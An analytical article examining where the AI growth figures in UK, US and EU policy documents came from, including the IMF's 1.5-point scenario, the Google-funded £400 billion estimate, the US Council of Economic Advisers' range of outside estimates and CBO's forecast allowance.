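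None of this appears in the box. Bloomberg Law's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024), published the same day, reported that the IMF "predicted" gains of 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year for Britain, which seems a fair reading of the IMF's phrase "are expected to range". The IMF had begun presenting the scenario as a forecast before any British minister used the number.

### How ministers quoted it

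Labour ministers first used the figure on 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election. The UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan*, which announced that Clifford would write his report, said that the economic impact "hinges on the wider development and adoption of AI". It added that "realisation could be gradual" and that the country could "ultimately" see gains of up to 1.5 percent a year. Peter Kyle used the same cautious wording in a written statement published by UK Parliament.

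In its press release of 13 January 2025, the UK government no longer used the words "gradual" and "ultimately". It wrote that "if AI is fully embraced" it could boost productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. It also correctly gave the unit as percentage points instead of percent.

The January phrase "fully embraced" is a fair translation of the IMF model's assumption that AI is "adopted at its maximum potential", and it describes that assumption better than the July wording did. But all three scenarios assume full adoption, and only one of them gives 1.5 percentage points. Britain could adopt AI as fully as the model allows and still get 0.9 points if AI turned out to be less helpful to the workers who use it. Ministers can encourage adoption, but they have little control over how capable the technology is or how well it suits British jobs.

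Dropping the word "gradual" probably did more harm. The model's ten years start when firms adopt AI, and Cazzaniga and colleagues had written that the pace of adoption was hard to predict. A government with a growth target for the current Parliament has good reason to care whether those ten years start in 2025 or 2035. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that strongly favours AI, quoted the same IMF figure in *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* and added that it was "highly uncertain" when the gains would appear.

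The government can reasonably defend its use of these figures. It wrote "as much as" for the rate and "up to" for the money, and put an "if" in front of each. The IMF's own wording, "expected to range", was firmer. A ceiling of 1.5 points is also not absurd, since the OECD's economists, using different inputs, later put the top of their range for Britain at 1.3.

That defence works for the sentence's wording, but not for the government's use of the figure as the main economic number in a document that opened with an unqualified promise. "As much as 1.5" is consistent with a gain of 0.1. The IMF had published a lower figure beside the higher one, and the press office could have included it by adding "0.9 to".

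Peter Kyle left both numbers out of his opening statement to the House of Commons that afternoon, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Monday 13th January 2025* (2025). When an MP asked about small businesses, he instead cited the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official budget forecaster. He said that if businesses across Britain fully adopted digital technology, it would add 0.5 percent to productivity and give the Treasury £27 billion of fiscal headroom, meaning room to spend within its own budget rules. A one-time rise of 0.5 percent would add only about £15 billion to output, and the Treasury would collect well under half of that in tax. The £27 billion makes sense only if productivity growth is half a point higher for several years.

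Some of the press dropped the conditions altogether. The GB News report *Starmer promises to make Britain 'AI superpower'* (O'Donnell, 2025) ran under a headline about a tech overhaul "to deliver £47bn a year to economy". Intelligent Data Centres' headline, *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan*, described a possible gain in output as a spending commitment.

Ministers kept using the IMF's figure for some months, but the conditions they attached to it changed. In April 2025 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a technology minister, restored the clause about adoption but not the one about gradual gains, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page. In July Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, told the Lords that the gain would come "if we embrace it fully and safely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025). The word "safely" was the government's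 addition, since none of the three channels in the IMF's model involves safety.

### Rebuilding the £47 billion

The government's press release gave no method for the £47 billion, and neither Jones nor Livermore mentioned it. Ministers did explain a similar-looking figure, £45 billion of savings from digitising public services, in a letter to a Commons committee listed in UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* (2025). The nearest thing to an official calculation of the £47 billion is a chart of British output per hour, running to 2033, in Frontier Economics' *Assessing the returns from investing in AI*. The report repeats the 1.5 points and the £47 billion beside the chart, which it credits to calculations by Frontier and DSIT, the science and technology department. Officials therefore seem to have had a projection covering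 about a decade.

What follows is a reconstruction. Take a GDP of about £2.9 trillion, add 1.5 percent a year for ten years, and leave everything else unchanged:

£2.9 trillion × (1.015¹⁰ − 1) ≈ £466 billion

The extra output in the tenth year is about £466 billion, which matches the IMF's 16 percent. Dividing it by ten gives £46.6 billion, which rounds to £47 billion. A second calculation, using official figures for gross value added (£2,568 billion in 2024) and underlying growth of about 1.7 percent a year, gives a similar result of about £479 billion after ten years, or £48 billion for each year.

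So the £47 billion is probably the average amount by which the gain *grows* each year. Suppose a worker's pay goes up by £1,000 every year for ten years. By the tenth year the worker earns £10,000 more than at the start, and over the decade the extra pay averages £5,500 a year and totals £55,000. "An average of £1,000 a year" correctly describes the rises, but most people would take it to mean the extra money. The same ambiguity runs through the government's sum:

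| Way of counting the gain from 1.5 points a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra output in the first year | £44 billion |
| Average increase in the gain from one year to the next | £47 billion |
| Average extra output per year over the decade | £250 billion |
| Extra output in the tenth year | £466 billion |
| Total extra output over the decade | £2.5 trillion |

An ordinary reader of the press release would take "an average £47 billion" a year to mean the third row of the table. On that reading, AI would need to add only about 0.3 percentage points a year, a fifth of the 1.5 points given in the release's previous sentence. If the reconstruction is right, the government understated its own scenario by a factor of more than five. That looks more like confusion than exaggeration, and it may help explain why the £47 billion attracted less criticism than the £400 billion.

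By November 2025 ministers had moved to the OECD's range. In another answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the same department, gave the 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points and £55–140 billion that Narayan would repeat a year later. The rate had gone down but the sum of money had gone up, because the new sum is the extra output in a single year, after gains have built up since 2024.

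This time the department published its working, in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026). Officials assumed that 5 percent of firms used AI in 2024 and that the share would multiply by a constant factor each year until 2034, when it would reach 30, 47 or 60 percent. In the middle case it is 19.2 percent in 2030, about 41 percent of its final level. The OECD's middle rate, 0.97 points a year, adds up to 10.1 percent over ten years, and officials counted 41 percent of that as achieved by 2030:

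10.1% × 0.408 ≈ 4.1%, and 4.1% × £2,840 billion ≈ £117 billion

The method is cautious about timing, because the S-shaped adoption curve that the OECD had assumed would bring more of the gain forward to 2030. Applying the same steps to the IMF's 1.5 points, with the fastest of the three adoption paths, gives about £170 billion of extra output in 2030.

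## Where did the UK's £400 billion by 2030 come from?

The £400 billion figure came from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a study by the British research and polling consultancy Public First, paid for by Google. Most of the study is about what Google's existing products, such as Search and Maps, do for the country. Clifford cited the consultancy and title in the last of the plan's nineteen footnotes. A reader could guess at Google's involvement from the title, but Clifford did not mention that Google had commissioned the work.

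Public First disclosed that Google had commissioned the report, but said Google had "not supplied any additional data" and did not endorse any of the estimates. The claim that Google did not endorse them is hard to reconcile with the foreword, where Debbie Weinstein, then Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland, repeated the £400 billion figure and called it "an untapped potential that can benefit everyone across the UK".

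### From job tasks to pounds

Public First described its method for AI in a few short points. It took the US government's database of about 17,000 work tasks in some 800 occupations and asked a language model, which it did not name, how likely AI was to at least halve the time each task took. It then weighted the tasks by their importance and frequency in each occupation, and combined the occupations using US employment and wages. Finally, it matched US occupations to British ones and assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect.

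Using a language model to rate tasks is understandable, because nobody could time 17,000 of them by experiment. But the ratings are judgements about what AI could do, and the threshold of halving the time was near the top of what researchers had measured. The experiments that Public First cited found gains ranging from 14 percent for customer support agents to 55 percent for programmers.

A bigger problem is that the ratings supply only one of the four numbers in the task-based formula, the share of tasks exposed to AI. Public First did not publish that share or the other three numbers, so outsiders can't redo the sum. They can only ask what it would take to reach £400 billion, and one set of inputs that does so is:

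0.60 × 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.57 ≈ 0.17

Britain's economy was worth about £2.5 trillion in 2022, and 17 percent of that is about £430 billion. Reaching that amount requires Aghion and Bunel's high figure for exposure (60 percent), a halving of the time spent on every exposed task, and adoption by every British firm by 2030.

### What the £400 billion measures

Clifford left the period unclear, but Public First's wording points to extra output in the single year 2030, because it equated the sum with "an annual growth rate of 2.6%". Six years of growth at that rate would make the economy about 17 percent larger, again a gain of a little over £400 billion. Google's *AI Works* (2025), a report on workplace training that Public First researched, and Stanton (2025), in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, a summary on Public First's website, later referred to £400 billion "in annual economic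 growth". This also presumably means annual output, since taken literally it would mean the economy grew by about 14 percent every year.

It is less clear whether AI adds the whole 2.6 percent. If it does, the study's estimate is twice the top of the OECD's range for Britain (1.3 percentage points) and well above the IMF's best case (1.5). If 2.6 percent is instead Britain's total growth rate with AI, Britain would have gained some of the £400 billion without AI, and Clifford was wrong to call it "additional".

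Public First's tax estimates were also imprecise. It estimated that Britain would be 16 percent richer had growth not slowed after the financial crisis, and that public services would have had over £150 billion more as a result. Sixteen percent of the economy is about £400 billion. Yet Public First estimated that a £400 billion gain from AI would give public services £200 billion.

### Ten to twenty years, or seven?

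The study dates from 2023, so its headline figure covers only seven years, although its method is based on a change that takes 10 to 20. Public First may have counted only the part of the gain that would arrive by 2030, but it did not publish that step.

The missing step matters because the eventual gain implied by £400 billion in 2030 depends on how quickly AI's effect arrives. Assume that adoption started in 2022 and followed a standard S-curve, with half the effect reached at the midpoint. If the full effect takes ten years, about nine-tenths of it would have arrived by 2030, and £400 billion would be close to the full gain. If it takes twenty, only about a third would have arrived, and the eventual gain would be around £1.2 trillion, nearly half the size of the 2022 economy. The published method is therefore compatible with the 2030 date only if adoption runs at the fast end of the study's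 own range or AI's eventual effect is very large.

Public First later assumed adoption at the slow end of the range. Its *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, commissioned by Microsoft, estimated that AI and cloud computing could raise GDP by over £550 billion by 2035, equivalent to 2 percent a year of extra growth. Unlike Public First's report for Google, it named the model that rated the tasks (GPT-4), added labour's share of British income, and stated its timing, an S-curve lasting about 20 years from 2022. It estimated that a rollout five years slower would cut the 2035 gain by over £150 billion. On the original 20-year curve, the 2030 gain would be roughly £200–250 billion, little more than half of the £400 billion projected in the Google report.

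### The other company figures

Three months after Clifford's plan came out, Google warned in *AI Works* that up to half of the £400 billion depended on workers adopting AI. It attributed this to "subsequent analysis" and gave no further details. The split is puzzling because the original method counted only time saved on tasks people do at work, and it is hard to see how half of that gain could come without workers using AI. Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns* quoted Weinstein calling the report a "call to arms". It also quoted Peter Kyle, who responded with promises about skills and did not question the figure.

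At the time, 34 percent of workers used generative AI at work. *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity* (Alessi, 2026) reports that the share was 73 percent by June 2026 in a further Google and Public First survey, though only 15 percent of the workforce were classed as advanced users.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also arrived at £400 billion, but its figure is a cumulative total over ten years. *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right* (Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues, 2026) estimated that widespread use of off-the-shelf AI tools would add 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, worth £400 billion over the decade. If firms in twelve industries also rebuilt their work around specialised tools, the gain would be 0.8 points a year, raising the ten-year total to £1 trillion.

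BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* gives enough detail to estimate the extra output in a single year. BCG assumed that the share of firms making serious use of AI would rise from 8 percent in 2026 to 76 percent in 2036, following the path of internet adoption by British firms. On that path, about 31 percent of the gain arrives by 2030. The £400 billion total then implies about £24 billion of extra output in 2030, and the £1 trillion implies about £60 billion.

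| Estimate | Who paid | Headline | Extra growth a year | Extra output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2023 | Google | Over £400 billion by 2030 | 2.6% (may include growth without AI) | £400 billion |
| Public First, later report | Microsoft | Over £550 billion by 2035 | 2% | About £200–250 billion (calculated here) |
| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | BCG | £400 billion over a decade | 0.3 points | About £24 billion (calculated here) |
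| BCG, specialised tools in twelve industries | BCG | £1 trillion over a decade | 0.8 points | About £60 billion (calculated here) |
| UK government, 2026 | UK government | £55–140 billion in 2030 | 0.4–1.3 points | £55–140 billion |

BCG's low figures partly reflect its later start and its decision to count only what AI can do today. The UK government's estimate also assumes no significant improvement in AI itself, as officials noted when they published it. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so someone who expects that to continue can reasonably think both estimates are too low. Public First did not make that argument when it produced the £400 billion figure.

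### What Google asked for

Public First's report for Google also lists policies that "Google suggests". Google wanted a National Skills Service to accredit short courses, and public research spending consistently above the OECD average. It wanted officials to assess how new rules would affect innovation, with advice from a panel that included industry. Google, which sells cloud computing, also asked for a UK Research Cloud that would give researchers more computing power and data through a partnership that included technology companies.

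Google expanded the list in *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024), a policy paper with the same title as Microsoft's report. It came out in September, while Clifford was working on his plan, and opened with the £400 billion figure. Google added requests for faster grid connections for data centres, cheaper electricity, and a legal right to mine text and data for commercial AI training. It also asked ministers to consider carefully any binding rules for the most advanced AI developers, to avoid losing investment and talent. Silicon Republic's *Google says UK could be 'left behind' in the global AI race* (2024) described this as another case of big technology companies using the threat of lost innovation to resist regulation.

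Much of this resembles Clifford's recommendations, which included at least twenty times more public computing power for AI research by 2030, special zones where data centres would get planning approval and power sooner, text and data mining rules at least as competitive as the EU's, more retraining, and reports from regulators on how they have helped innovation.

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, though, because Google and Clifford could have drawn on the same sources. An independent review for the government had already called for more public computing, and Patrick Vallance, later the science minister, had urged a clear policy on mining text and data. Google's 2024 paper cited both.

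Parts of Clifford's plan also went against Google's likely interests. He proposed a state unit to invest in British AI companies, some of which might compete with Google, and warned against depending on a single hardware supplier. He also backed a larger AI Safety Institute, which Google had not asked for in the 2023 study, and did not adopt Google's research spending target.

### How officials repeated the figure

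Once the government had published the £400 billion figure in Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, officials cited the plan as the source. The UK government's October 2025 press release, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, credited the plan and quoted Google's public policy director for the UK, but did not mention that Google had paid for the estimate. It also presented a possible gain from AI as the size of a "skills gap", which nobody had measured. Google's blog attributed the figure to "previous research from Public First", and Google used Clifford's plan to support its own recommendations in *AI Works*.

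On 28 January 2026, two parts of the UK government gave different figures for 2030. Phil Smith, chair of the state skills agency Skills England, wrote in a government blog post about an AI training scheme that AI could add £400 billion by then. *Free AI training for all*, the government's press release for the same scheme, gave the new official estimate of up to £140 billion a year. By June, the science and technology department had settled on the lower range, which it used in the *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026).

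### Is commissioned research good enough?

There is a decent case for using such work. Companies that build or install AI know things about it that academics don't, and they will pay for estimates of a single country that nobody else is producing. Public First disclosed its client, belongs to the Market Research Society and the British Polling Council, and publishes its polling tables. There is no evidence that Google influenced the number. BCG sells the kind of AI projects that its report recommends, yet it published its formula and sources, wrote that its model was "not a GDP forecast", and produced growth rates below the OECD's. (It did take the upper end whenever a single source gave a range.)

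However, the professional standards cover polling, not the modelling that produced the £400 billion. Results can also favour a sponsor without any interference, because the sponsor chooses the question, decides whether to publicise the answer, and can hire the same consultancy again if it likes the work. Google's managing director wrote the report's foreword, and probably would not have done so if it had found a small gain from AI.

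Public First's estimates of how much AI could save the public sector show how widely such figures can vary. It estimated savings of over £12 billion by 2030 in work for Microsoft, and up to £38 billion a year by 2030 in work for Google Cloud, according to Burgess in *AI could be the key to unlocking a more efficient UK public*. A minister could honestly quote either figure, since the two may cover different uses of AI and both could be right.

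On balance, commissioned research is usable if outsiders can check it, and they can't check the £400 billion. Clifford could also have used the IMF's best case for Britain, which ministers quoted on the day the plan came out. On the government's later method, that would give less than half as much in 2030.

Two other claims in the plan have even less evidence behind them. Clifford wrote that AI assistants can free up to 20 percent of an employee's time, and that AI can cut the time needed to produce final documents in professional services by 20 to 80 percent. His only source for both is "Business leader interviews, August 2024". He did not say how many leaders took part, which companies they ran, or whether they had measured the savings or guessed them. Twenty percent is a full day of a five-day week, and managers who have just bought an AI system may well overestimate what it saves. Public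 First had already cited several published experiments on writing and customer support in the report that Clifford used for the £400 billion.

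## What growth figures did America's AI Action Plan rest on?

America's AI Action Plan contains no projection of growth, productivity or output, so it has no counterpart to Britain's £400 billion figure. The closest it comes to an economic figure in its 28 pages is a promise that a revived chip industry will create "thousands of high-paying jobs", for which it gives no source or date. Most of its thirty footnotes cite statutes, executive orders and agency documents, and none cites an economic study.

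The administration made its economic case in January 2026, six months after it released the Plan. The President's Council of Economic Advisers listed outside estimates of what AI could add to GDP, which ranged from about 1 percent to 45 percent.

### What the Plan offers instead of a number

The White House plan opens by claiming that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". It then predicts that AI will bring an industrial revolution of new materials, drugs and ways to harness energy, an information revolution that changes education and media, and a renaissance that includes mathematical breakthroughs and the reading of ancient scrolls.

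Most of these are discoveries or new products, which the task-based formula leaves out. If they arrive soon, Acemoglu's estimate will prove far too low, but the Plan gives no reason to expect them in one decade rather than another. It also quotes a passage, again without a figure, from Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he said that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

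The plan's later section on adoption describes the bottleneck as the "limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations, and names healthcare as an especially slow sector. This is close to what the OECD's economists found, since their estimates depend heavily on how fast firms adopt AI. It fits less well with the plan's opening claim. Hospitals in Ohio and Lyon can both gain from the same scan-reading software, whether or not America has the largest AI industry. Leading the industry brings profits, tax receipts and military advantages, but most of the productivity gain goes to whoever uses the technology well.

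The Plan also includes sensible proposals for measuring the gain, which implies that the government did not know how large it was in July 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, would help measure "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks" in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. The statistical agencies would use data they already collect to study AI's effect on jobs and wages. A new AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

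America's AI Action Plan makes a stronger claim about jobs than its own proposals justify. Its introduction promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, "not replacing it", but five pages later the plan recommends money for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI.

Leaving out growth figures was reasonable in one respect, since the Plan is mostly a list of instructions to federal agencies, which don't need a GDP forecast to speed up permits. After what happened to the £400 billion figure, avoiding a headline number was arguably wise too. But it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, nobody can hold the administration to a larger promise, and it never had to say how much growth would justify the costs.

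### The growth figures officials published in 2025

The administration was willing to publish growth estimates for its other policies. In June and July 2025, shortly before the Plan came out, the Council of Economic Advisers produced three:

| Policy | The Council's estimate |
|---|---|
| The One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law | More than 1 percentage point a year on GDP growth for four years |
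| Deregulation across the whole economy | 0.3–0.8 percentage points a year for two decades, or 6–17 percent of GDP by 2045 |
| Energy policy, leaving out deregulation and any interaction with AI | At least 0.3–1.2 percent of GDP by 2035 |

The deregulation estimate matters most here because removing "red tape" is the first item in the Plan. The Council later wrote that deregulation would benefit the AI sector "along with other sectors". This claim covers federal rules in general, so it doesn't show how much growth would come from fewer rules on AI.

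The Council's case against state AI laws has the same weakness. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at what the Council calls state-level barriers. To show that excessive regulation does harm, the Council cites studies of how regulation in general affects consumer prices, business start-ups and poverty rates. The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade body whose members pay to comply with such rules, published one of them in 2014. None of the studies covers AI laws, most of which were too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

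### The list of studies that came afterwards

The justification for the plan came in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world economically, and the Council asks whether AI could cause a second such divergence. In April 2026 the administration reused most of the text as chapter 5 of the Economic Report of the President, titled *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*.

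The Council made its own estimates for tax, deregulation and energy policies, but for AI it collected nine from elsewhere and gave no central figure. Four are from companies: Goldman Sachs, the consultancies McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. One is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The other four are from academic or official research: Acemoglu's paper; a 2022 article by Alonso and colleagues; a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; and *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a working paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

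The first three columns below follow the Council's January table. The last is a conversion into yearly rates, which the Council did not make.

| Estimate | Rise in GDP | Period and region | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years, US | 0.09–0.16 points |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years, US | 0.15 points |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years, US | 0.2–0.5 points |
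| McKinsey | 2.4–4.1% | Long run, world | No date given |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7–19.5% | Long run, US | No date given |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years, world | 0.7 points |
| PwC | 1–15% | 10 years, world | 0.1–1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years, US | 1.8–3.8 points |
| Hanson | 45% or more | World, if AI can do all human tasks | Growth of 45% a year |

Acemoglu's figures are higher here than the 0.7 percent in his task calculation because they measure GDP, which also rises with the extra capital that firms install. The Goldman Sachs row may look low because it shows the bank's worldwide estimate. The bank's economists had also estimated that American productivity growth could rise by 1.5 points a year, which would add up to about 16 percent over a decade. Four of the estimates in the list are for the world and five are for the United States, and the American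 ones are more relevant to an American policy.

The Council also gave PwC's estimate as 1 to 15 percent in its table but as 8 to 15 percent in the accompanying text, where it called this one of the high estimates. The lower bound of 8 percent may be a mistake, and it remained in the April version.

Even so, unlike British ministers in January 2025, the Council put the low estimates beside the high ones, named the author of each and said that the wide range reflected "the high degree of uncertainty". Britain's 1.5 points a year would be above most of the estimates in the table.

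The Council was less careful with its growth comparison. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and the autumn of 2025, against 1.1 percent for the G7. The Council finds this "not surprising", given the members' "forward-looking view of AI". But the growth came before membership, since Qatar joined only in January 2026, so the comparison reflects which countries Washington invited more than it reflects AI.

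### The two figures of 45 percent

The figure 45 percent appears twice in the Council's table, with different meanings. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the economy would be up to 45 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, while Hanson estimates growth of 45 percent every year. At Hanson's rate, the economy would double in less than two years and be about 41 times its original size after ten.

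Hanson's figure applies only if AI can do everything that people do at work. Normally growth slows as firms add machines, because each machine needs people to run it and the number of people grows slowly. A second laptop does little for an accountant. If machines could do the accountant's job as well, a firm could add machines and workers together, simply by buying more machines. Growth would then depend on how quickly the economy could copy its own equipment:

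growth rate ≈ (share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − wear and tear

If an economy reinvests half its output, each dollar of machines yields a dollar of output a year, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, annual growth is 0.5 × 1 − 0.05, or 45 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and Hanson's model is more detailed. Today a dollar of American capital yields roughly a third of a dollar of output a year, so the result depends on machines becoming much cheaper as well as much more capable.

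The argument is coherent, and the companies building AI take its premise seriously. The Council notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual tasks humans can, or something beyond it. It says AGI is "generally outside the scope" of its analysis, but it still used Hanson's result as the top of its range, writing that AI could increase GDP by "1 percent up to more than 45 percent". Hanson's figure is a yearly growth rate, but the Council presented it as a one-time rise in GDP.

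In the April chapter, the White House replaced Hanson's number in the table with "See note" but kept the sentence. The highest rise in GDP that either text supports is the 45 percent estimated by Aldasoro and colleagues.

Like the IMF's work on Britain, that estimate assumes a productivity gain rather than deriving one. Aldasoro and colleagues drew on studies showing that AI raises workers' output, and modelled AI as a permanent rise in productivity that differs by industry. Their model shows how that gain spreads through investment and consumption. According to the Council, the 20 to 45 percent range comes from versions in which AI affects every industry at least a little. If AI makes little difference to construction or care homes, the increase should be smaller.

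### Does heavy investment rule out the low estimates?

The Council itself wrote that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" in the table. If AI had already added 1.3 percent in half a year, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.9 to 1.6 percent over a decade would look implausibly low.

An annualised rate is the pace over a short period scaled up to a full year, so six months at an annualised 1.3 percent adds about 0.65 percent to GDP. That is below every estimate for the United States in the table. Neither text shows how the Council calculated the 1.3 percent.

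The bigger problem is that the two numbers measure different things. Money spent on a data centre counts towards GDP while it is being built, whether or not its computers ever do anything useful. Acemoglu and the others estimated how much more the country will produce in ten years because people use AI. The Council partly concedes this in a footnote, which describes the 1.3 percent as the effect "before any productivity gains from that investment are reaped".

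The Council presumably meant that the productivity gains would come on top of the boost from investment. That could be right, but only if investment stays high, since the boost disappears if companies stop building, and if the electricians and engineers would not otherwise have been working on something else.

The Council's own account of past investment weakens the inference further. To explain why productivity statistics lag behind technology, it attributes much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, and says investments made in the Great Depression produced gains in the 1950s and 1960s. With delays that long, a huge building programme in 2025 is compatible with a small gain by 2035.

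The argument is stronger when it starts from the companies' motives. They are spending their own money and expect customers to pay for the result, and if data centres earn even an ordinary return, national output will rise. Their spending is decent evidence that well-informed people expect large gains, but weaker evidence that they are right, and the Council itself warns that "not every AI-related investment will be profitable".

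Later work supports separating spending from productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four US Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence up to about June 2026. They found a sharp rise in data centre investment but only small effects on productivity across the economy so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

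Jason Furman, who chaired the Council under President Obama, takes a similar view of AI's effect so far but is more hopeful about the future. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (roughly, "Has AI really raised productivity?"; 冯, 2026) reports that Furman thinks AI still affects the American economy mainly through demand, and that it has added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. But he expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. If AI accounts for most of that extra point, the gain over ten years would approach 10 percent, several times Acemoglu's estimate. So the Council may well be right that the lowest estimates are too low, but the investment figures don't show it.

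### The risks that have no price

Neither the Plan nor the Council's two texts estimates the cost or probability of any risk from AI, though the Plan names several. It says the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to use where lives are at stake. It warns that powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that AI could help malicious actors synthesise dangerous pathogens. It proposes government testing of models and stricter checks on who buys synthetic DNA, but does not estimate how much harm these measures might prevent.

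The Council's economists report that employment is falling for people early in their careers in jobs exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service. They also write that AI might break the historical pattern of new technology creating jobs if it can work as independently as people do. Their treatment of AGI is hard to defend. The most optimistic growth rate in their range comes from AGI, yet they leave its implications, "both economic and otherwise", for further study and don't discuss its dangers.

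### What Congress's forecasters allow for AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget forecasts for Congress, had to choose a single number rather than a range because lawmakers use its projections to judge what they can afford. Its earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, had described even the direction of AI's effect on federal spending and revenue as uncertain.

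CBO included AI in its February 2026 forecast, a month after the Council's paper. The CBO summary mentions faster productivity growth as firms adopt generative AI but gives no figure. Two think tanks put CBO's figure at 0.1 percentage points. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, describes it as a boost to productivity over 2026 to 2036. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from the centre-left Third Way, specifies that it is extra TFP growth per year.

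Over ten years that adds about 1 percent to TFP. If firms respond by investing more, as they usually do, GDP might rise by up to 1.5 percent. This almost exactly matches the Acemoglu and Penn Wharton estimates, so CBO adopted a figure from the part of the table that the Council had just described as all but ruled out.

CBO's allowance reflects economic developments up to early December 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Budget forecasters also have good reason to be cautious, because if Congress spends money expecting growth that never comes, it has to borrow to cover the shortfall. Still, 0.1 percentage points was the official figure for planning the federal budget, about a fifteenth of the rate British ministers had quoted a year earlier.

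CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) also projects modest overall growth, averaging 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. It expects the gains from AI and the 2025 tax law to offset other changes in 2027 and 2028, including slower workforce growth as immigration falls. The administration expects 3.0 percent a year, according to AEI. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 percent larger under the administration's projection than under CBO's. To close that gap alone, AI would have to add about 1.2 percentage points a year, close to the best case in PwC's estimate.

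In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, gave a higher forecast of 5 percent growth for 2027. That August, the economist Menzie Chinn wrote in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* that growth reported so far was following the average private forecast from April. Chinn does not connect Hassett's number to AI. The size of the forecast matters because of the national debt. Ma (2026) reports in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* that CBO's director thinks steadying the debt through growth alone would take 5 to 6 percent a year, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has 3 percent in mind. To reach the director's figure, AI would have to add 3 to 4 points a year to CBO's 1.8 percent. Among the Council's estimates, only the top of Aldasoro and colleagues' range and Hanson's imagined economy would provide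 that much.

The administration has used its hopes for AI directly in its demands for lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan, reporting on the February forecast, describe AI productivity gains as central to those demands. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve and now its chair, has made the same argument, which is that if AI lets firms produce more at lower cost, the central bank can allow faster growth without causing inflation. The size and timing of the gain matter a great deal here, unlike in a race with China. A boost of 0.1 points a year would justify almost no change in rates.

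The data-centre building boom may even be raising prices for now. Carollo and colleagues found that prices had climbed for goods that data centres need, such as memory chips. Furman told 冯 that the boom was putting upward pressure on prices, and the economist Ilian Mihov told the same reporter that cutting interest rates in the hope of an AI miracle was too optimistic.

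## What growth figures did the EU's competitiveness documents use?

The EU's official case for AI contains no projection of how much AI will add to growth. Mario Draghi wrote in September 2024 that the effect on overall productivity was still uncertain, and the Commission strategies that followed promised faster productivity growth but gave no figure. Later that September, a study commissioned by Google put the possible gain at 8 percent of GDP, or €1.2 to 1.4 trillion.

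### Draghi's argument from the internet boom

*The future of European competitiveness* (2024) explains why the EU has fallen behind the United States. The Commission asked Draghi for his personal vision, so the report isn't an official position, but the Competitiveness Compass of January 2025 turned much of it into a work programme.

Draghi's main evidence is historical. Output per hour in the larger European economies rose from 22 percent of the American level in 1945 to 95 percent in 1995, then fell below 80 percent. He attributes the fall mostly to the internet years, when Europe created few large technology companies and its other firms were slow to adopt digital tools. Excluding the main technology industries, productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year in ten EU countries and 0.8 percent in the United States between 2000 and 2019. Including the rest of the EU removes most of that difference.

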